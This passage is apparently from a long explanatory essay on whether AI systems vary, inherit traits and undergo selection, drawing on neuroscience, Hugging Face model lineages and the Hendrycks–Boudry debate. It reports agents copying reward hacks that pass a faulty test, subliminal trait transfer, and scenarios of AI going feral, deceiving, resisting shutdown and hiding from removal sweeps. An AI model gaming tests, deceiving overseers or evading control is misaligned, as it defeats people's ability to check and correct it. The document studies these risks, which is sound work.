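| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent, and some are far harder than others. Still, the calculation shows why a model can improve for a long time before it finishes any task unaided, and then start finishing many within a short period. Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

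The models did better where the task was clear, as in coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to judge for themselves what mattered, a pattern that arithmetic does not explain. Frontal patients likewise pass tests with clear tasks and fail those that require this kind of judgment. Mowshowitz similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but having great trouble working out what the user wanted. At Every, a company of about 30 people, nobody who tried the model switched back to it, and it tended to stop too early when asked to build a complete program. But these are impressions, and others in the same post praise the model highly, especially for mathematics. Similar failures also don't imply a similar cause. E.V.R. had lost brain tissue needed for such decisions, whereas a model may have had little training on tasks for which nobody can write a clear test.

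The number of functions machines have reproduced depends on the standard. Machines have reproduced most of the frontal-lobe functions on Liu and colleagues' list if a good score on a structured test is enough. If they must perform a function reliably through a working day without supervision, they have reproduced language, recognition and a growing number of narrow skills, but not yet judgement.

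### Does it matter that the machine works differently?

*At a glance* compares AI to glass crystals, which sparkle like diamonds, and brain emulations to lab-grown diamonds. The comparison is apt for studying epilepsy in a computer, because a trained model has no neurons that could misfire. It matters much less for evolution, because most new models are derived from earlier models, not from brains. If a model plans well and its successors inherit that ability, selection can favour it, whether or not anything similar happens in a prefrontal cortex. Selection similarly improved the wings of both insects and birds, although they evolved separately.

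Mechanism does affect how well a machine's success carries over to new conditions. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a simulation to fail more often than an emulation when conditions differ from those in its training data. A lineage of trained models could therefore do well for many generations and then do badly when customers' demands changed. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that this weakness is smaller than critics of trained networks used to think, but Epoch's results show that it remains.

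The difference also affects what a copy has to include. A person's working memory is part of the brain, so an emulation of the whole brain would contain it. Part of a model's working memory is in the software around it, which another company may own and which a copy of the weights does not include. A copy of only the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, made in July and run in the standard setup, would have scored 7.8 per cent. It would have needed the surrounding software as well to score 38.3 per cent.

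## Does the brain itself think by variation and selection?

Some psychologists and neuroscientists hold that thinking is a selection process, in which the brain produces many candidates and keeps the best. If they are right, a machine that faithfully copied a brain would have a kind of evolution going on inside it, even if it were the only copy. They disagree about whether the brain selects whole ideas, connections between neurons, or patterns of activity that one circuit copies from another.

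### Blind variation in thought

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people solve new problems by coming up with ideas without knowing which will work, testing them in their heads and keeping the ones that do. He called this blind variation and selective retention. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) stresses that "blind" does not mean random. For example, someone who tries the keys on a ring one after another follows a strict order, but her search is blind if she has no idea which key fits.

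Campbell never defined blindness exactly, so Simonton did, using three numbers between 0 and 1. For a given idea, p is the probability that the thinker comes up with it straight away, u is how useful it is, and v is how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. The idea's sightedness is p × u × v, and its creativity is (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). A routine solution, with all three numbers at 1, is perfectly sighted and not creative at all. An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9), and whose usefulness the thinker partly knew beforehand (v = 0.5), scores 0.405 for creativity and 0.045 for sightedness.

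Critics such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg object that creative people guide their search for ideas rather than searching blindly. Simonton's formulas don't really answer this objection. They make highly creative ideas blind by definition, since an idea that the thinker expected to work cannot score well for surprise. Experiments are needed to find out how much people search blindly.

The theory also owes less to Darwin than it seems. Campbell did not cite him, and the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar account in 1855, four years before the *Origin of Species*. Darwin bought Bain's book but never read it. Simonton used to call the theory Darwinian and now considers that a mistake.

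Campbell described how people gain knowledge and left open what neurons do. A program that produced and tested one idea at a time would fit his description without containing a population.

### Selection among connections

The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and two colleagues proposed in 1973 that a growing brain makes more connections than it needs, and that activity then stabilises the useful ones while the rest disappear. Experiments have since confirmed that developing brains lose many surplus neurons and connections. Changeux later extended the idea to adult thought. He suggested that neurons spontaneously form many short-lived patterns of activity, and that the brain stores the few that match sensory input.

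Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for research on antibodies, developed a related theory from 1978 and named it neural Darwinism. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) explains that the brain selects among neuronal groups, each containing hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons. Cell growth, movement and death before and after birth produce groups with different wiring. Experience then strengthens the synapses of groups whose responses help the animal and weakens others. Groups in separate areas also exchange signals in both directions, which coordinates the selection across the brain. In this theory, selection works on differences in fine wiring, which would explain why brains of the same species vary far more than an engineer would tolerate in a machine.

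Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and then turned to neuroscience, wrote in 1989 that he could find no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and what happens in the developing brain. He proposed calling the process "group formation". He also liked to call the theory "neural Edelmanism", according to a recollection on Web of Stories.

Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, made Crick's objection more precise. Neuronal groups do not reproduce, so a group that happens to develop good wiring cannot pass it to other groups. Changeux's original process has only one round, a long period of growth and then a long period of pruning, which Godfrey-Smith would class as mere culling.

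Edelman agreed that selection in the brain works by strengthening populations of synapses, whereas evolution works by differences in reproduction. But he thought his critics had misunderstood what selection is, and the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod took his side.

### The same formula without reproduction

The dispute lasted because the mathematics of selection does not require reproduction. George Price meant his equation to be general enough to cover someone choosing a radio station by turning a dial. If w stands for the growth in a neuronal group's strength instead of its number of offspring, the selection term is positive whenever better groups grow stronger. A nonzero selection term is therefore evidence of evolution only if the things counted reproduce.

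Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence, has the same feature. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has one of two diseases and gives each a probability of 0.5. A test comes back positive, which happens in 80 per cent of people with the first disease and 20 per cent of people with the second. The doctor multiplies each probability by the likelihood of a positive test for that disease, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, and divides both by their sum, 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

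Now suppose that two types of bacteria each make up half of a population, and that the first leaves eight offspring for every two from the second. Multiplying each type's share by its fitness and dividing by the mean fitness gives new shares of 0.5 × 8 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 2 ÷ 5 = 0.2. A second identical round would raise both the doctor's probability for the leading disease and the leading bacterium's share to 0.94, although nothing reproduces in the doctor's head.

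| Bayesian updating | Selection |
|---|---|
| probability before the evidence | share of the population now |
| likelihood of the evidence | fitness |
| total probability of the evidence | mean fitness |
| probability after the evidence | share in the next generation |

In theory, a brain that updates its beliefs in this way would behave exactly like an evolving population. But updating, like selection with exact copying, cannot introduce anything new. If the patient has a third disease to which the doctor gave a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero however well the disease explains the test result.

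According to Erden and Faltings (2025) in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, training an artificial neural network has a similar limit. They describe the random initial weights as a pool of variation from which training selects once, with no way to add new variation on top of what the network has learned. By that description, ordinary training is more like Changeux's pruning than like evolution.

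### What copying adds

Computer experiments can test whether copying matters in practice. Fernando and colleagues compared several ways of designing a controller for a robot that had to steer towards a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under changing light. The simplest method, hill-climbing, makes a small change to one design and keeps the change if it improves the design. Another version uses a population of designs and gives the better ones more chances to improve, but no design can replace another. The evolutionary version also copies good designs over bad ones.

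With the same number of trials, the evolutionary version reached the maximum score of 1.00 in every run. The population without copying averaged 0.382, and the best kind of hill-climbing from random starting points averaged 0.149. Copying lets the whole population move to the best solution found so far and keep searching from there, instead of leaving some designs stuck at mediocre ones.

This was one task, chosen for its difficulty, and copying does not always help. In 1994 a simple hill-climber beat an evolutionary method on a problem researchers expected to suit evolution. Fernando and colleagues also admit that nobody has fully explained why copying helps when it does. Still, the gap between 0.382 and 1.00 is a good reason to care whether the brain copies or only strengthens.

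### A brain model that copies

Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and their colleagues have designed circuits that could copy patterns of neural activity. Their approach, Darwinian neurodynamics, treats these patterns as what reproduces. A pattern spreads when one circuit makes another produce the same activity, while the neurons stay in place.

Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, built such a model and tried it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. They used ten cities and 100 small networks of 1,000 simulated neurons each. The model works as follows:

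1. Each network starts by producing a random signal, a single level of activity that rises and falls over time.
2. A fixed rule turns the signal into a route. Each city has its own moment in the signal, and the route visits the cities in order of the signal's strength at those moments. If the strengths for cities A, B and C are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the route goes from A to C to B.
3. The program measures the route. A shorter route gives the signal a higher fitness.
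4. Each network compares its signal with those of its neighbours, and the network with the best signal becomes the teacher.
5. The learner adjusts its output connections until its own signal roughly matches the teacher's. Its old signal disappears.
6. The match is never perfect, so the learner's signal may stand for a slightly different route. If that route is shorter, the learner becomes a teacher in the next round and passes the change on.

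The researchers can also add random noise to the copied signals. The networks don't represent distances or maps, and the only information they receive about the problem is which signal scored better. Czégel and colleagues suggest that the brain's reward system, in the basal ganglia, might supply such a score.

In the run they present, the model found the shortest route after 11 generations. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and 100 networks can try at most about 1,200 of them in 11 generations, less than 1 per cent. Random guessing would rarely find the shortest route that quickly, but this was a single run on a small problem, and specialised programs solve far larger ones.

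Czégel and colleagues also varied the noise, using a different set of puzzles. The population kept its good solutions and improved on them as long as the noise was low. Above a certain level, performance collapsed because copying errors destroyed good signals faster than selection could spread them. Performance declined only gradually when they made selection less strict. A brain that worked like this would therefore need fairly accurate copying between circuits, which is hard for living tissue to achieve.

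An earlier model, in *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017), shows more directly what copying with errors contributes. Its networks store patterns as memories and recall the nearest one when prompted. When the networks could only recall and select, the system found only the best pattern already stored. When they could also learn altered copies of the selected patterns, it found solutions that were not stored at the start. On the hardest problem, with 2^100 possible patterns, this took about 10,000 steps.

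Szilágyi and colleagues estimate that real synapses need seconds to minutes to store a new pattern reliably. At one step a second, 10,000 steps would take nearly three hours. That is too slow for a sudden insight in conversation, but not for a problem that someone thinks about for an afternoon.

### Does the cortex copy patterns?

There is no direct evidence that a circuit in the cortex copies an activity pattern from another circuit, that copying errors are passed on, and that better patterns spread as a result. Fernando and colleagues wrote in 2012 that "we do not know" whether such units of evolution exist in the brain. De Vladar and Szathmáry (2015), in *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, conceded that experiments had not proved neuronal copying, and Czégel and colleagues still treated its basis in the brain as unknown.

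Some experiments come close to showing parts of the process. One neuron can acquire another's pattern of responses to incoming signals, which Fernando and colleagues regard as the simplest case of copying. Networks of cortical cells in a dish can be trained by stimulation to reproduce its timing. In living mice, researchers have used light to train a group of neurons in the visual cortex to fire together, and have later reactivated the group. This supports the kind of memory that Szilágyi's team assumed. These experiments show that activity leaves lasting traces, but a trace is a copy in the evolutionary sense only if other circuits can copy it again.

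Szilágyi and colleagues point out that neuroscientists already describe information as being copied when it passes from short-term to long-term memory, or from specialised areas into working memory. These transfers make it plausible that the brain thinks by variation and selection, but moving one item between stores is different from producing many competing versions over dozens of rounds.

The strength of the evidence therefore differs greatly among the three proposals. The brain certainly prunes connections and strengthens useful ones, and people often solve problems by trial and error in their heads. The idea that they do this through evolving populations of activity patterns remains a hypothesis, though there are working computer models of it.

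### A searching mind in a population of copies

If the hypothesis is true, a brain emulation would have to include the rapid changes in synapses that do the copying, which a wiring map alone would leave out. Engineers can add evolutionary search to a program whether or not brains use it, so they would lose little if the hypothesis is false.

A population of machine minds would not evolve in either case merely because each thinks by selection. The immune system is an example of evolution confined to one body. Cells that recognise a germ multiply and mutate, and those that recognise it best multiply further. Children do not inherit the cells selected this way, so the improvements end with the parent.

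The same would hold for a thousand copies of an emulated engineer that each spend a night evolving bridge designs in their heads. By morning the designs differ and some are excellent, but there are still a thousand engineers, and none has been copied more than another. Selection among the engineers begins only when the quality of their designs affects which of them get copied. Even then, the new copies inherit the night's discoveries only if the owner copies the engineers as they are in the morning instead of using the original file.

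## Do today's AI systems vary, inherit traits and undergo selection?

Emulated engineers do not exist, but people already copy and modify trained models on a very large scale, and they often record which model they started from. These records are good evidence about variation and heredity. Selection is harder to establish. Companies, customers and hobbyists influence which models get copied, and researchers disagree about whether this is controlled breeding or is becoming uncontrolled selection.

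### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. Many developers start from someone else's model. They may fine-tune it (continue its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job), attach an adapter (a small file of extra weights), or store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on the site's 1.86 million models and drew family trees based on what uploaders said about parent models.

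One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The model had eighteen direct descendants, and only two of these had descendants of their own. The family grew to 147 models over five generations. Some other lineages on the site span nearly forty generations.

To measure family resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata is a short structured description of facts such as the model's task, languages and licence. They counted the terms in each description, gave more weight to terms that few descriptions contain, and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Five other measures, some based on the models' longer documentation pages, gave broadly similar results.

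Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, as Godfrey-Smith's standard of heredity requires. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes two at random, each child shares eight traits with the parent but only about 6.4 with a sibling, because the two children usually change different traits. If both children make the same two changes, they share all ten traits with each other but only eight with the parent.

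Changes between parent and child models on Hugging Face tend to go in particular directions. Across 320,065 parent-child pairs, the licence changed in 15 per cent of cases, mostly from restrictive to permissive terms. The task changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes fitted a single sequence of tasks. Base models often support many languages, and their descendants tend to support fewer, usually including English.

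In the Price equation, all these drifts belong to the copying term, not the selection term. Models clearly differ in how many descendants they leave, as the Granite family shows. But we can't tell from a family tree alone whether the two children with descendants of their own were better models or just had better-known uploaders.

Metadata is also a poor substitute for DNA, because details such as a model's licence do not describe its abilities. About 30 per cent of derived models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so siblings may look alike partly because their uploaders used the same tool. The study also misses every relationship that uploaders did not declare. The best evidence that abilities are heritable is fine-tuning itself, since a fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights.

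### Traits that pass without anyone intending it

Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. Laufer and colleagues compare this to sexual reproduction, though they found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of descent. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can inherit the teacher's behavior without receiving any of its weights.

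A student model may also inherit traits that its teacher's outputs do not seem to contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, with no reference to cats. They then fine-tuned a student on those numbers, and in some cases its responses also expressed a love of cats. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two smaller models with public weights, from the Qwen and Gemma families.

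LoRA, the method named in the title, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If the title is right, the effect depends on how developers train the student and is not a general feature of how models inherit traits. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for the models in which the effect was most reliable. At least in the affected models, a developer who inspects the training data may not know everything the new model will inherit from the old one.

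### Where the variation comes from

Kruijssen (2026) argues in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that heritable variation is "not naturally present in modern AI systems". A single large model cannot vary by itself. A group of models can vary, but its members become more alike if they all train for the same goal on the same data. Random changes to a well-trained model make it worse on average, so developers have no reason to keep them.

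Kruijssen therefore added variation on purpose. He let the weights of many models drift at random and combined their predictions, giving most influence to the models that had recently been most accurate. Each mutated model was worse on average than a carefully trained one. But after about 80 per cent of the unpredictable changes to the problem, the best model was a mutant that happened to suit the new conditions. The tests used simple artificial prediction problems, so they are weak evidence about language models, but they illustrate why a population may need variation that makes most of its members worse.

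The argument about convergence is sound for models that share a goal. Developers on Hugging Face have different goals, such as detecting explicit pictures or summarising text, which keeps their models different. Much of the variation among AI systems comes from differences in what people want. That variation could shrink if people's wants became more alike, and the drift towards English shows that this sometimes happens.

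Most of this variation is directed. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to measure how much the direction helps by collecting 935 experiments in which researchers removed or altered part of a model and recorded the effect. When they removed a whole component, performance fell in 68 per cent of cases and rose in 13 per cent. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, 1 to 6 per cent of mutations are beneficial.

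Spiro takes the difference as the advantage of directed search over blind search. That number is shaky because removing a part from a finished design is not much like adding something new to the next version. The results also varied with how the experiments were collected. None of the 140 that Spiro gathered by hand improved performance, while 15.3 per cent of those that a language model extracted did. Engineers undoubtedly do better than chance, but this study does not establish by how much.

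### A cheat that spreads from agent to agent

Behaviour can also spread among agents whose weights never change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of automatic tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

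Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' earlier programs, which the system labelled as accepted if they had passed the tests and rejected if they had not. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

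| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

In a small way, this process meets Lewontin's conditions, with cheating and honest methods as the variants. Agents who see a method tend to reproduce it. In the first experiment every cheating agent wrote its own code, so the copies resembled the original without being identical. The automatic test favoured cheats, although nobody wanted them. The label also affected how often agents copied the cheat. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying by Luna agents fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

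Cheating sometimes began without the experimenter introducing it. In teams that began with an empty record, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

Heredity was much weaker from one task to the next, and the habit largely ended with the conversation that carried it. When the same agent moved to a second problem with an empty record, it cheated in 70 per cent of cases after seeing an accepted cheat, and in 32 per cent otherwise. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

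Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the following rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. This is more like a disease outbreak that dies down than an evolving lineage. A cheat could last longer if the system saved accepted work in a shared memory or used it to train later models, but Vaid leaves this question open.

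### Does competition already select for selfish AI?

These studies show that AI systems vary and inherit traits. The long-running dispute is about selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will readily meet all three of Lewontin's conditions and that competition will then favour selfish systems. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense.

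Hendrycks expects companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people, and because those that refuse will lose to their rivals. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will often earn its owner more. Owners will also switch off an agent they can easily do without sooner than one their whole business depends on. Over many generations, the remaining agents would be those that bend rules, gather resources and make themselves hard to remove, even if nobody had asked for such agents.

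Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Trained networks, which even their makers do not fully understand, replaced such programs because they performed better. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that any model has become selfish.

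In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. Breeders, for example, have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so by this test the systems are domesticated.

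Boudry and Friederich also place AI well away from the paradigm end of Godfrey-Smith's spectrum. Engineers make large, planned changes, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Companies also borrow one another's ideas, which mixes the lines of descent and makes it hard to tell whose success a later model continues.

In their view, market competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents can ruin an airline. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a far wider range of uses than aircraft and that its inner workings are harder to understand. They do not dwell on a further difference in who bears the risk. An airline's customers are on the plane when it crashes, but a company whose agent quietly breaks rules may profit while others are harmed. Competition rewards safety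 only to the extent that those who choose the product suffer when it is unsafe, or that the law holds them liable.

Domestication also does not make AI systems safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, which they call "going feral": if AI systems escaped human control and competed to reproduce, they would probably evolve to be selfish and to resist being switched off.

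### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher warned in *PNAS* that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, which correspond to domestication, from "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond to going feral.

Boudry answered Müller and colleagues first in an essay and then in *PNAS*. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of the essay, accepts their distinction and emphasises which traits selection favours and who controls reproduction. Boudry's fuller version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disputes how close the second scenario is. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that produces new versions of coding agents, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replied that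 people still choose the tests that determine which agents leave offspring, unlike in Tierra, a digital world where programs compete for memory and processing time.

Müller and colleagues also objected that nobody centrally controls models with public weights. Users, hobbyists and competitors copy and change them, which in their view looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answered that this describes most of the history of breeding. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan, often without realising it. He added that having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction, because different people want different things.

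The Hugging Face data support both sides in part. A person made or approved most of the changes, so this is not blind selection. But the original developers have little control over their models' descendants. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the same terms, yet when the licence on a descendant changes, it most often changes to one with no such terms. Many breeders can still move models in one direction if they all want the same thing, as the drift towards English shows. The number of breeders matters less than whether any of them can see a dangerous trait and has a reason to select against it.

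Selection can also continue after a company releases a model. The company may favour obedience, while a social media platform favours whatever keeps people watching and a criminal favours the ability to get past filters. Boudry classifies all of this as breeding by people with bad or selfish aims, comparable to tobacco companies making cigarettes as addictive as they can. This fairly describes who is responsible, but it does not make the resulting systems less harmful.

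### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even when people fully control it. Testers judge a complex system by its behaviour, just as a farmer judges a cow by its milk, and may never see a rare but disastrous fault. Suppose a model fails badly once in every 100,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then use the model for ten million tasks, they can expect about a hundred such failures.

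Vaid's experiments show a more direct way this can happen. The people who set the tests wanted correct programs, but one test was faulty, so selection favoured cheating. This process differed from both blind evolution and breeding for a desired trait. An AI reviewer recognised and rejected nearly all the cheats, but 34 per cent of agents that saw a rejected cheat still went on to cheat.

In their original paper, Müller and colleagues also argued that AI differs from farm animals in the traits people select for. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that traits such as milk yield do not affect a farmer's ability to control which cows reproduce, so thousands of years of breeding have not weakened that control. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, which a system would need to deceive people or escape them.

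Boudry replies that chess programs have been getting stronger for decades without becoming harder to control. He argues that greater ability does not create a wish to dominate. Somebody would have to program such a wish, or it would have to evolve through thousands of generations of blind selection.

The example is weaker than it looks because a chess program knows nothing about its own training or the people who might replace it. Boudry and Friederich made this point themselves, and they expected developers to build systems with such knowledge because those systems would be more useful. They also granted that an already selfish system could use that knowledge to hide its selfishness from its breeders, but they replied that this assumes the selfishness the theory was supposed to explain.

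Still, ability and obedience can go together. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats as the other models and refused to copy them. Vaid suggests that differences in training may explain this, and doubts that Claude failed to work out how to cheat, since it identified the faulty test every time. Selecting for ability therefore does not have to weaken control, but it makes mistakes more serious, because a more capable system can do more with any unwanted trait that its developers overlook.

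The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks language models often appear to deceive because they have learned from human stories and continue whatever story they are given. An evolutionary explanation would require deceptive models to leave more descendants than honest ones over many generations, but companies currently retrain models they catch deceiving. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whatever its origin, gives a system power over people and could help the system start reproducing on its own.

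### Viruses, antibiotics and escape

Nobody in this dispute doubts that uncontrolled selection among capable AI systems would be dangerous, but some biologists have thought it impossible without self-replication. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help, and adds that improving oneself is not replication. Evolution itself does not require unaided replication, since the RNA that depended on an enzyme for copying still evolved. But AI systems would need it to evolve outside human control, and the *PNAS* paper cites experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so.

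Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He compares this to the spread of computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage until defenders learn to recognise it, and decades of this contest have not produced a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down feral ones.

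Computer viruses are a doubtful precedent for programs that could redesign themselves, because people write nearly all of the viruses' improvements. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. Defenders can cope with programs that change only when a human programmer rewrites them, but this is much weaker evidence that they could cope with programs that redesign themselves in response to each new defence. Boudry does mention that early humans, a clever species, hunted many large animals to extinction, but he argues that feral AI would face capable, domesticated AI rather than slow-witted prey.

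Müller and colleagues' most persuasive biological point is that any imperfect attempt to get rid of such systems selects for the ability to evade it, just as antibiotics kill ordinary bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and 100 of them have a variation that helps them hide from defenders. Each sweep removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 10 per cent of the hidden ones. If both kinds spread at the same rate, hidden copies will outnumber ordinary ones by about 73 to 1 after three sweeps.

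| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one sweep | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| After two | 100 | 81 | 45% |
| After three | 1 | 73 | 99% |

The defenders have removed more than 99.99 per cent of the copies, and nearly all that remain are good at hiding. If these survivors multiply again, the next million will be much harder to find. Boudry accepts this argument, but it holds only if the copies differ in ways that they pass on and the survivors can reproduce without permission. Where people control reproduction, removing a model does not free its relatives to multiply.

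Müller and colleagues conclude that humans must have complete, centralised control over how AI reproduces. This would prevent uncontrolled selection, but it would be extremely hard to achieve now that people can download more than a million models and copy them at home.

Nobody has good evidence about how soon any of this could happen. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. That principle is a reason to act before the timing is known, but it isn't evidence about the timing. Their earlier warning of a "Wuhan moment" added to the confusion. Boudry objected that, unlike AI, the coronavirus behind the pandemic came from a lineage that had been evolving in the wild for a very long time. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew how such viruses reach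 humans and could have restricted those routes in advance.

### Measuring whether a system can evolve

A warning that uncontrolled selection is near is hard to act on unless somebody can tell when a system has come closer to it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks that regulators already recommend. Present checks mostly concern what a model can do and how people intend to use it. The new one would examine the whole system around the model for five properties, and the evidence on each is uneven:

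| Property | What assessors would look for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | agents that start new copies without a person | people still make most copies |
| Heredity | prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code that persist | strong in fine-tuned models, weak in Vaid's agents once the conversation ends |
| Variation | rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, self-modification | plentiful, and mostly directed by people |
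| Selection | rewards, benchmarks, popularity, sales, evasion of controls | present, sometimes through faulty automatic tests |
| Access | browsers, cloud computers, robots, office systems | already routine for many agents |

No single property is enough for evolution, but several can appear together without anyone planning it. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one long run. Such an agent varies and has a kind of memory. If it could also start copies that kept its revisions, evolution would require only that some copies succeed more than others.

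The proposal links the assessment to conditions for release. Agents could not rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would have to log risky actions independently and show in advance that they could shut the system down, even under unfamiliar conditions.

Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but do not give numbers. Some thresholds would be fairly easy to define. For replication, assessors could count how many new copies each copy makes on average without human approval. A lineage dies out if that average is below one and grows until something stops it if the average is above one. For heredity, assessors could use comparisons like Vaid's, in which passing on only written notes reduced the gap between exposed and unexposed agents from 38 percentage points to 7. Selection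 would be harder to measure because assessors would need to follow many variants long enough to see which traits are associated with leaving more copies.

That requires records of descent. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep them for prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges as well as for models. Hugging Face shows that records on this scale are possible, but its records are voluntary, so uploaders leave out many relationships. A derived model's documentation is also, on average, only about half as long as its parent's.

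## Would evolution among machines keep producing new things, or stall?

Complete records of descent would show whether selection is acting on AI systems, but not whether it will keep producing new adaptations, which the strong claim requires. Since about 1990, artificial life researchers have tried to build computer worlds where new adaptations keep appearing, but most of these worlds stalled. Newer systems are far more productive because they use language models to write the mutations, though most have run for only days or weeks.

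### What counts as open-ended

An evolving system is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of organism and never settles into a nearly stable state in which nothing fundamentally new happens. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, takes this definition from the report of a workshop in York, which counts programs as organisms too. The participants concluded that no single test would do. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, set out the marks that the workshop proposed instead:

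- New adaptations, or new kinds of organism, keep appearing.
- Organisms, or the interactions among them, keep growing more complex.
- Evolvability itself evolves. For instance, a lineage whose mutations become less often fatal can try out more variants.
- Major transitions occur, as when single cells became parts of animals.

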